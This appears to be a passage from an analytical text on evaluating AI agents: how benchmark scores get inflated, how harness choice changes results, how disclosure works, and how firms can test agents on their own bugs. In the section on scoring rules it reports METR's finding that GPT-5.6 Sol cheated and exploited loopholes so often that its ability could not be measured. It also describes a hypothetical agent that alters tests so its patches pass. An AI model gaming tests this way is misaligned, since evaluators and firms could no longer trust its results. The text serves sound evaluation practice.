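A provider can raise a score without seeing the questions, by training on material that resembles them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70 percent raised the model's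 win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on the other tasks they tried.

Providers had unequal access to this practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. A weaker provider with more of the data could therefore raise its Arena score more easily than a stronger provider with less, the reverse of what Spence's model requires.

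### Choosing the harness

The scaffold a tester puts around a model is usually called a harness. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark in the cost example above, gives agents unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

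| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

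OpenAI had argued for its own set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game afresh as it played. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI says that its products use these settings and that the resulting scores therefore give a better idea of what customers will get. ARC Prize defends the minimal official harness as the fairer way to compare providers, and now publishes both results.

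Each side is right for a different kind of customer. An AI agent includes its scaffold, so a better scaffold is a real improvement if the customer gets it too. OpenAI's customers can, because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer may use, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. A firm deciding whether to rent Astra with those features should therefore give more weight to the 99.9 percent score, if performance on puzzle games matters to it. A firm that plans to put several providers' models into its own scaffold should look at the 62.7 percent score.

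A specialised harness is an easy way to impress buyers who compare scores from different harnesses. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9 percent, achieved with a specialised harness, with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard one. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is still a very large rise. But TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from 30.2 percent without it. A near-perfect score with a specialised harness therefore doesn't show which of two models is better, even when one scores twice as high as the other under the same conditions.

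### Why silence should count against a seller

In Spence's model, a credential is believable because earning it uses up resources. A score can also be believable because somebody can check it, which makes that waste unnecessary. Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) and Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) worked out what sellers do when they can reveal the truth or stay silent but cannot lie. Milgrom concluded that buyers should expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

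Suppose providers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, every provider knows its score, and publishing is free. If buyers assumed that a silent provider had the average score of 50, every provider above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below until only a provider with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers learn every score.

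The argument fails if a provider might have nothing to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. He reports good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't distinguish a silent seller with a bad product from one who learned nothing. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose buyers know that half of the providers never ran the test. They should rate a silent provider at about 41, and every provider that scored below 41 will stay silent. If only one provider in ten has not run the test, the rating falls to 24.

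If there were only one standard benchmark, buyers could reasonably assume that every serious provider had run it. But there are dozens, so a provider may have an innocent reason for omitting a score, such as not having run that benchmark or thinking it irrelevant or broken. OpenAI has published its reasons for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified, and a provider with an embarrassing score could now give the same reasons.

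Providers can also find a favorable result more easily when they choose which benchmarks to report. If ten equally capable agents are compared on twenty benchmarks and chance decides each winner, each agent will come first on two benchmarks on average and has an 88 percent chance of coming first on at least one. Nearly all ten providers could then truthfully advertise a first place.

Even after choosing a benchmark, a provider can choose among runs. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes up facts) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI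 offered a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until just before a launch. A buyer who sees only the final number can't tell which of these happened.

### When a third party publishes the score

A certifier may have little reason to reveal everything it learns, even though testing the product itself and publishing the result ought to remove much of this discretion. In a 1999 paper on certification intermediaries, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier may choose to disclose only whether a product meets a minimum standard. As an extreme example, suppose products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and a certifier sells a seal for just under $50 to any seller who wants one. If buyers assume that a product without the seal is worthless, every seller will buy the seal. Products with the seal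 are then worth $50 on average, the certifier takes nearly all of that, and buyers learn nothing. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

ARC Prize published its whole table for Astra, but the provider decides what to put in its own advertising. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 percent. Beside its results, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

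Singh and colleagues combined data on two million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that certain companies could keep unfavourable results out of the public record. The Arena let them test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

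Testing many versions raises the best score even if the versions are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so a provider that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 copies will score on average about 20 points above the model's true level.

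Real variants differ, so choosing the best one also finds a better model, at least by the standards of Arena voters. Two versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which benefits a customer who gets the winning version. But the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one on sale. The size of the advantage from testing several variants is also uncertain. The paper's main text reports a simulated advantage of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently.

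### What many scores can still establish

A defender of benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that nobody should rely on one score. If inflating the score on one benchmark costs $200,000, inflating the scores on thirty costs $6 million, more than the $5 million that a strong reputation was worth in the earlier example. Inflating only one of the thirty scores by 20 points raises the average by less than a point. This defense works only if someone other than the provider chooses the benchmarks and runs the tests, and if each benchmark has to be gamed separately. The second condition sometimes fails, because training on all the public code on the internet may contaminate several coding benchmarks at once.

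Independent testers do run such comparisons, and their results can differ from the providers' best numbers. Astra launched with near-perfect scores on several tests, but the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to TNW, that was no better than the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 67, level with two other models and three points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the general index with harder tasks and more private questions, which it says are meant to prevent gaming.

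Both indexes put Astra a few points behind Fable 5.1. But the indexes come from the same company, so comparing rankings from many unrelated benchmarks would be a better test of the reply.

Outside testers can also confirm that a provider reported its own score honestly. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how the center checked its testing set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had picked a lucky run. But OpenAI later judged about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, and a second tester who runs the same broken tasks will get the same misleading score.

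Holding the harness constant makes comparisons fairer, but the results are specific to that harness. Epoch AI normally runs SWE-bench Verified with one simple scaffold, cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that an agent can't look up the fix. When it upgraded the scaffold and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and stopped showing the old results in its main chart, because showing old and new scores together would have made gains from the upgrade look like differences between models.

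A firm can reasonably use a broad, independently run index to cut a list of twenty agents to three. But the index averages over other people's tasks, so the firm wouldn't know whether any of the three succeeds 80 percent of the time on its own database code. It would have to test them on some of its own bugs to find out.

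## Work-sample tests and structured assessment

A restaurant that asks an applicant to cook a meal is using what personnel psychologists call a work sample, a test in which applicants do part of the job. Psychologists judge selection methods by predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

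If validity is r, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform r standard deviations above the average applicant. Suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants, whose scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The people hired will perform 0.95 standard deviations above the average applicant if the validity is 0.54, but only 0.58 above if it is 0.33.

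### How well tests predict human performance

Those two validities are the older and newer estimates for work samples. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised decades of research on 19 selection methods, and their figures became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the evidence and lowered most of the figures.

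| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Much of the difference comes from a correction for range restriction. Researchers want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but they can only measure the performance of people who got the job. If the firm used the test to choose whom to hire, the low scorers are missing and the correlation comes out too small. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.6 of that among all applicants. The usual correction then increases the observed correlation by about two thirds.

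In most of the studies, researchers gave the test to people who already worked at the firm. The firm had hired them in some other way, so their scores still covered most of the range. Suppose the firm had used a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, and had hired three applicants in ten. The standard deviation of test scores would have shrunk only to about 0.9 of its value among all applicants, so the correction should be around 10 percent. Earlier reviews took large correction factors from the few studies that tested applicants and applied them to all the others.

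For structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, the average observed correlation in the older review was 0.28. Allowing for errors in supervisors' performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and a range correction based on 14 of 245 studies then raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction and combined the result with a newer review to get 0.42. The older figure for ability tests also rose from an observed 0.28 to 0.51 after correction. A correction that large would make sense only if firms had hired people by a method that correlated at least 0.8 with the test.

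The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues replaced the 1974 review that Schmidt and Hunter had used with a 2005 review of 54 studies. Its average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in measuring performance. The 2005 review had made no range correction, so Sackett and colleagues had none to remove.

Critics object that leaving out the correction is itself a subjective choice. Sackett and colleagues agree that some restriction probably remains, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They calculated that correcting for the most restriction they consider plausible raises the estimates only to 0.34 for ability tests and 0.36 for work samples. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether greater restriction is realistic.

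Validity also varies from one setting to another. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten it falls below 0.18, compared with 0.21 for work samples. An employer worried about choosing a test that predicts poorly therefore has some reason to prefer the work sample, despite its lower average.

### From ranking people to measuring an agent

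A firm choosing an agent to fix its bugs needs to know what share of them the agent will fix, as well as how the candidates rank. A test could rank ten agents correctly without showing whether the best one fixes more than 80 percent of the firm's bugs.

A work sample can't easily measure a person's probability of success on the job. An applicant being watched for an afternoon will probably try harder than in an ordinary week, and will also learn on the job. An agent with no stake of its own doesn't have this reason to try harder during a test. If a firm tests the same model and scaffold it plans to use, on bugs drawn at random from its own queue, the share of bugs fixed directly estimates the agent's probability of success. This assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, and that the provider doesn't switch models afterwards.

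A manager who picks the test bugs by hand will tend to choose clear-cut ones that are easy to grade. Suppose 60 percent of the bugs in the queue are routine, which the agent fixes with probability 0.95, and the rest are hard, which it fixes with probability 0.6. Its success rate across the queue is 0.81, but on a test where 80 percent of the bugs are routine, it would be 0.88. Bugs that the firm has already repaired are convenient for testing because it knows a correct repair for each, but they leave out the ones that engineers gave up on.

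The firm's code is less likely than open-source code to have been in the model's training data. To keep the model from seeing the answers, the firm still has to delete the project's later history, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, and hide the grading tests and any discussion of the repair.

**Deciding what counts as a failure.** Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They count unacceptable conduct as failure, as well as wrong results. An agent that fixes a bug but copies customer records to an outside server has failed, even if the patch is correct. Testing the patch would not reveal this, so the firm also has to check the agent's log and compare the whole system before and after the run.

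Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and hands the task to a person. A simple success rate would penalise this. If a correct fix again gains $100, a wrong one loses $400, and a bug handed back is worth nothing, an agent that fixes 34 of 40 bugs and gets six wrong is worth $1,000. An agent that fixes 30, hands back eight and gets two wrong has a lower success rate but is worth $2,200.

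The firm should write these rules down before it sees any patches, and give every agent the same bugs and instructions. Trying out an agent for an hour on whatever comes to mind is closer to an unstructured interview, which has less than half the validity of a structured one when assessing people. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for agents, but unstructured trials have similar weaknesses. Candidates who face different questions are hard to compare, and an assessor without a fixed standard can be swayed by a confident explanation.

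### What 34 successes out of 40 can establish

Suppose the agent fixes 34 of 40 randomly chosen bugs. Its observed success rate p̂ is 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8 for delegating without review. Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval for the true rate:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 40 and z = 1.96 (95 percent confidence), the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.93, and the threshold is well inside it. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.8 would do at least this well 29 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.75 would do so about 10 percent of the time.

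The firm doesn't have to wait until the whole interval is above 0.8. If it started by treating every success rate as equally likely, its estimated chance of success on the next bug is now 35/42, or about 0.83. On that estimate, delegating without review is worth about $17 per bug, which is better than leaving the bugs alone. There is still a 26 percent chance that the true rate is below the 0.8 threshold, in which case the firm will lose money on average.

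The same result is much more decisive if the firm can review patches for $5 each and catch 90 percent of the bad ones. Reviewed delegation is then the best choice for any success probability between 0.32 and 0.99. The interval from 0.71 to 0.93 lies entirely within that range, so a larger test would not change the decision.

The formula assumes that the bugs are independent draws from the queue. If ten of the 40 come from the same faulty module, they provide less information than ten unrelated bugs. Running the agent again on the same bug provides a different kind of information, and how many times to do so is a separate question. A sample of 40 bugs also can't rule out a disastrous failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

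### Reliability beyond the success rate

Two agents that each fix 85 percent of the bugs may fail in different ways. One might fix the same 34 of 40 bugs every time and always fail on the other six. The other might have an 85 percent chance of fixing each bug. If the firm can recognise the kind of bug that defeats the first agent, it can keep those bugs for its engineers. Delegating any bug to the second agent carries some risk.

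Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed twelve metrics to measure such differences. They grouped the metrics into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
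| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (AUROC) and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is scored for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent that fixes the same 34 bugs every time has a consistency of 1. For the other agent, the score approaches 0.49 as the number of runs grows.

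Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

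Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and overall reliability by 0.03. Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected an error in a preprint's outcome consistency calculation, so the reliability figure may have changed.

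Part of this gap arises because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already recovered well from tool failures and changed formats, so those components had little room to rise. Outcome consistency had room to improve but remained low across all the models, as agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts.

The overall reliability score is also a poor guide to competence. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page on the study's dashboard, reports an accuracy of 20.5 percent on the airline tasks and an overall reliability of 0.70. The model's robustness was 0.98 because rewording the instructions or breaking a tool can't much lower the success rate of an agent that already fails about four times in five. A firm should therefore look at reliability only after an agent has shown an adequate success rate.

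The individual metrics are more directly useful for designing a test. Several models did noticeably worse on GAIA when the same instructions contained typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing. If customers write bug reports that way, the firm should use the reports in the test without tidying them up. It should also check its answer key for errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. All accuracy scores rose when they excluded the faulty tasks.

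In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report results from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold might produce a different profile. They recommend that each firm build tests around its own data. They accept that the pattern of failures would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, but for unsupervised high-stakes work they put that threshold between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy.

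### How the scoring rule changes the result

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR could not settle on a measure of the model's ability. METR measures ability as a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

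According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports the results under that rule and two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
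| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same model output. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post because the evaluation involved sensitive information.

Leaving out the disputed runs removed much of the evidence from the longest tasks and made the interval very wide. It also overstates the success rate of an agent that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly. In the bug test, suppose five of the 34 successful patches passed only because the agent had altered the tests. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 0.85, and leaving them out gives 29 out of 35, or 0.83. Counting them as failures gives 29 out of 40, or 0.73, which is below the threshold. The last figure is the right one for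 this firm, because a patch that works only with altered tests doesn't repair the bug.

A patch written in good faith can also pass a test and still be unacceptable. METR earlier asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Some patches broke other code, and others fell short of the project's standards. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so a rejected patch was not necessarily worthless. But a firm that plans to use patches without review should grade at least some of them the way a maintainer would.

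Two benchmarks of paid work rely on human judgement throughout. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work on each of 240 freelance projects. At launch in autumn 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the expert in just under half of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of projects.

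Providers have since replaced those models, so the launch scores are out of date as measures of what agents can do, but they still illustrate how much scores depend on the sample of tasks. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Many of the freelance projects take days and require video, 3D models or other media. Both are samples of real paid work, but neither closely resembles a queue of database bugs.

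### What changes when the candidate is software

Testing an agent avoids some difficulties of testing people. An agent doesn't get nervous, and it won't withdraw because a 40-bug test takes too much time. The firm also has more legal freedom. An American employer who relies on a test with a large gap between the average scores of Black and white candidates may have to show that the test is related to the job. Sackett and colleagues report gaps of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.79 on ability tests, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews. An agent has no right to equal treatment as a candidate, although discrimination law can still apply to how it treats customers.

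Coaching largely disappears too, since nobody sells practice material for one firm's private bugs. But unless the firm runs the model on its own machines, the provider receives every test bug the agent works on and could use it for training if the contract allows. The firm should therefore keep some bugs in reserve for later tests.

A human's work sample also measures only that person. Ten engineers who pass will have different weaknesses, so one may notice what another missed, whereas ten copies of the same agent are more likely to make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so if the test misses a weakness in handling one kind of bug, that weakness could affect every bug of that kind in the queue.

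An agent's test results also go out of date more suddenly than an engineer's, because the agent can change whenever the provider updates the model or someone at the firm edits its instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. To do this, the firm needs to keep the bugs, the scoring rules and the original results so that it can run the same test on the new version and compare.

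## Predicting success on a particular task

A test on a random sample of bugs gives the firm one success rate for its queue, but the firm delegates bugs one at a time. In the earlier queue, 60 percent of the bugs were routine and the rest were hard. The agent's average success rate of 0.81 is just above the threshold for delegating without review, and delegating everything earns the firm an average of $5 per bug. But the firm earns an average of $75 on each routine bug, which the agent fixes with probability 0.95, and loses an average of $100 on each hard one, which it fixes with probability 0.6. If the firm could recognise the hard bugs and delegate only the routine ones, it would earn an average of $45 per bug in the queue.

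An average can also make the firm too cautious. If half the bugs were hard, the average would be 0.775 and the firm would delegate nothing, although half the queue would still be worth $75 a bug.

### Why competence is uneven

Generative AI often answers one question excellently and a similar-looking one wrongly but confidently. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats it as an information problem. Quality varies from task to task within a single product, rather than from car to car as in Akerlof's market, and the user can't see which tasks the AI does well.

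Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders at random along the line, so that the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them. The AI has the correct answer at certain scattered points. For any task in between, it interpolates in a straight line from the nearest known answer on each side, which is the best anyone could do with that information. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

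d(X − d)/X.

The error is zero at the ends of the gap and peaks at X/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is X/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

A bridge illustrates what this means for users. Suppose its pylons are the known points, and the spans between them alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the bridge is safe only when the average is below 6 metres, it passes on the engineer's average but fails on the walker's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When points are scattered at random, the average gap a user experiences is exactly twice the average gap.

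Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres, but the walker still covers 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. A better AI may likewise make smaller errors everywhere yet remain just as uneven. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Filling the longest gaps first would help more.

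The engineer's mistake is to count every gap equally, as a benchmark might if it took one task from each subject area. The firm's own test avoids this mistake because bugs drawn at random from the queue fall into long gaps as often as the firm's future bugs will. So the test gets the average right, but it doesn't show where the gaps are.

To value that knowledge, suppose using the AI on a task is worth 1 − s/q and not using it is worth 0. Here s is the expected squared error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A blind user, who can't see s, must use the AI for every task or none, and should use it if the average error is at most q. If the known points have density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, the experienced gap is 2/λ, and the average error is a sixth of the experienced gap, or 1/(3λ). The blind user should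 therefore use the AI when 3λq is at least 1.

A user who can see s will use the AI only where s is below q. Suppose 3λq is 1, so that a blind user gains nothing on average. The informed user then uses the AI on roughly 62 percent of tasks and, by Gans's formula, gains 0.34 per task, about a third of the value of a perfect answer. If 3λq is 0.5, a blind user loses 1 per task, but the informed user still gains 0.18.

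A blind user gains nothing from improvements to the AI until 3λq reaches 1, whereas an informed user benefits from all of them. Beyond that point, seeing where the AI fails becomes less valuable because there are fewer tasks to avoid. Gans's model is theoretical, and it places tasks along a line, which is simpler than how real tasks are related. A firm also can't observe s directly, so it has to estimate it.

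### Ability minus difficulty

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond the high score* that an AI system that scores 30 percent in one domain and 80 percent in another isn't necessarily better at the second, since the tasks there may be easier. Similarly, a student who scores 70 percent on an easy exam may be less able than one who scores 60 percent on a hard exam.

Item response theory separates the two. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each candidate has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

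P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 0.5. An agent with an ability of 2 would fix a bug of difficulty 0 with probability 0.88, one of difficulty 1 with probability 0.73, and one of difficulty 3 with probability 0.27. To reach the firm's threshold of 0.8, ability has to exceed difficulty by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The firm should therefore give this agent bugs with difficulties up to 0.61 and keep the others. For an agent with an ability of 3, the limit would be 1.61.

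Researchers estimate both sets of numbers together by finding the values that best fit a table of who succeeded at what. Only the differences between the numbers matter, so researchers have to choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. The table doesn't need a result for every agent on every task. Suppose one agent fixes 88 percent of web bugs and 50 percent of database bugs, which makes database bugs harder by 2. If a second agent fixes half the web bugs, the model predicts that it will fix 12 percent of the database bugs, even if nobody has tried it on one.

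That prediction depends on the Rasch model's strong assumption that an agent that is better at one task is better at every task, so the second agent can't be a database specialist. Tešić and colleagues relax this assumption with "measurement layouts". They rate how much of each ability a task demands, infer each system's abilities from its results, and combine the two to predict how it will do on new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes a similar approach with 18 scales, 15 language models and 63 tasks. Its predictions for individual items were better than those of models that worked directly from the text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

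### Estimating difficulty before anyone tries the task

Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, such as a newly reported bug. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate such a task's difficulty from its features. They fit the Rasch model to published results on four coding benchmarks, then train a linear model to predict each task's fitted difficulty from a description of the task. For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty into the formula above.

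The description takes two forms. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The other is a language model's ratings of the task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easy the result is to check. The inputs include the problem statement, the code, the tests and the correct solution.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Ratings from problem statement | Ratings from all inputs |
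|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 |

The figures are AUROCs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on tasks held out of the training data. The last column is relevant to benchmark designers, who already have the solutions. A firm deciding whether to delegate a bug has the problem statement and its own code, but no solution and perhaps no test. With the problem statement alone, the predictions were noticeably better than the agent's average on three benchmarks and no better on GSO.

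The predictions also became less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, the ratings gave an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the language model's average success rate and about 0.91 for difficulties fitted to the actual results. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. A firm's private code is at least as unfamiliar as a new benchmark.

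**Splitting the agent in two.** Ability raises a similar difficulty, since a firm may want to pair a language model with a scaffold that nobody has tested it with. Ge and colleagues replace the agent's ability, θ, with the sum of an ability for the language model and an ability for the scaffold. They therefore assume that if one model adds 0.5 more than another in one scaffold, it will add 0.5 more in any other.

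For untested pairs of familiar models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, this gave an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 from using each task's average success rate. Before a new pair had attempted any tasks, the estimate of its ability was off by 0.79 on average. Testing the pair on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally accurate estimate, and after about 40 tasks the prior estimate made little difference. An error of 0.79 is large enough to matter to the firm, because an agent predicted to fix a given bug 80 percent of the time could really fix it 64 percent or 90 percent of the time.

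Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as providers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. A scaffold that relies on one provider's private features, such as OpenAI's adapter for preserving hidden reasoning, may help that provider's models a great deal without helping others at all.

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, predicted an agent's success from features that a program can count without a language model. Their data covered 45,769 bug-fixing tasks, which one agent had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. The agent succeeded every time on 49.8 percent of the tasks, failed every time on 32.5 percent, and had mixed results on the remaining 17.7 percent. The features predicted success with an AUROC of 0.863. Tasks tended to be harder when the repair was scattered over many separate edits and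 when the codebase was large.

A single agent made all the attempts, so differences in ability between agents can't explain this result. But 18 of the original 63 features, including some of the most informative, describe the correct repair. Al-Haque and Johnson present the method as a way to estimate difficulty in advance, and a benchmark designer, who already has the correct repair, can use it that way. The firm would have to guess how scattered the repair will be before anyone has written it.

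### A high AUROC can say nothing about the task

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, extended this research to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including mathematics, web browsing and office work as well as coding. Their 497 agents combined 216 models with 90 scaffolds. They also tested how well AUROC measures the quality of difficulty estimates, and found that a predictor that rated every task as equally hard still had an AUROC of 0.715.

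It did so because the results came from many agents. The AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and the two attempts in each comparison usually come from different agents. The prediction rises with θ − β, so if β is the same for every task, the more capable agent's attempt gets the higher prediction. That attempt is usually the successful one, because more capable agents succeed more often.

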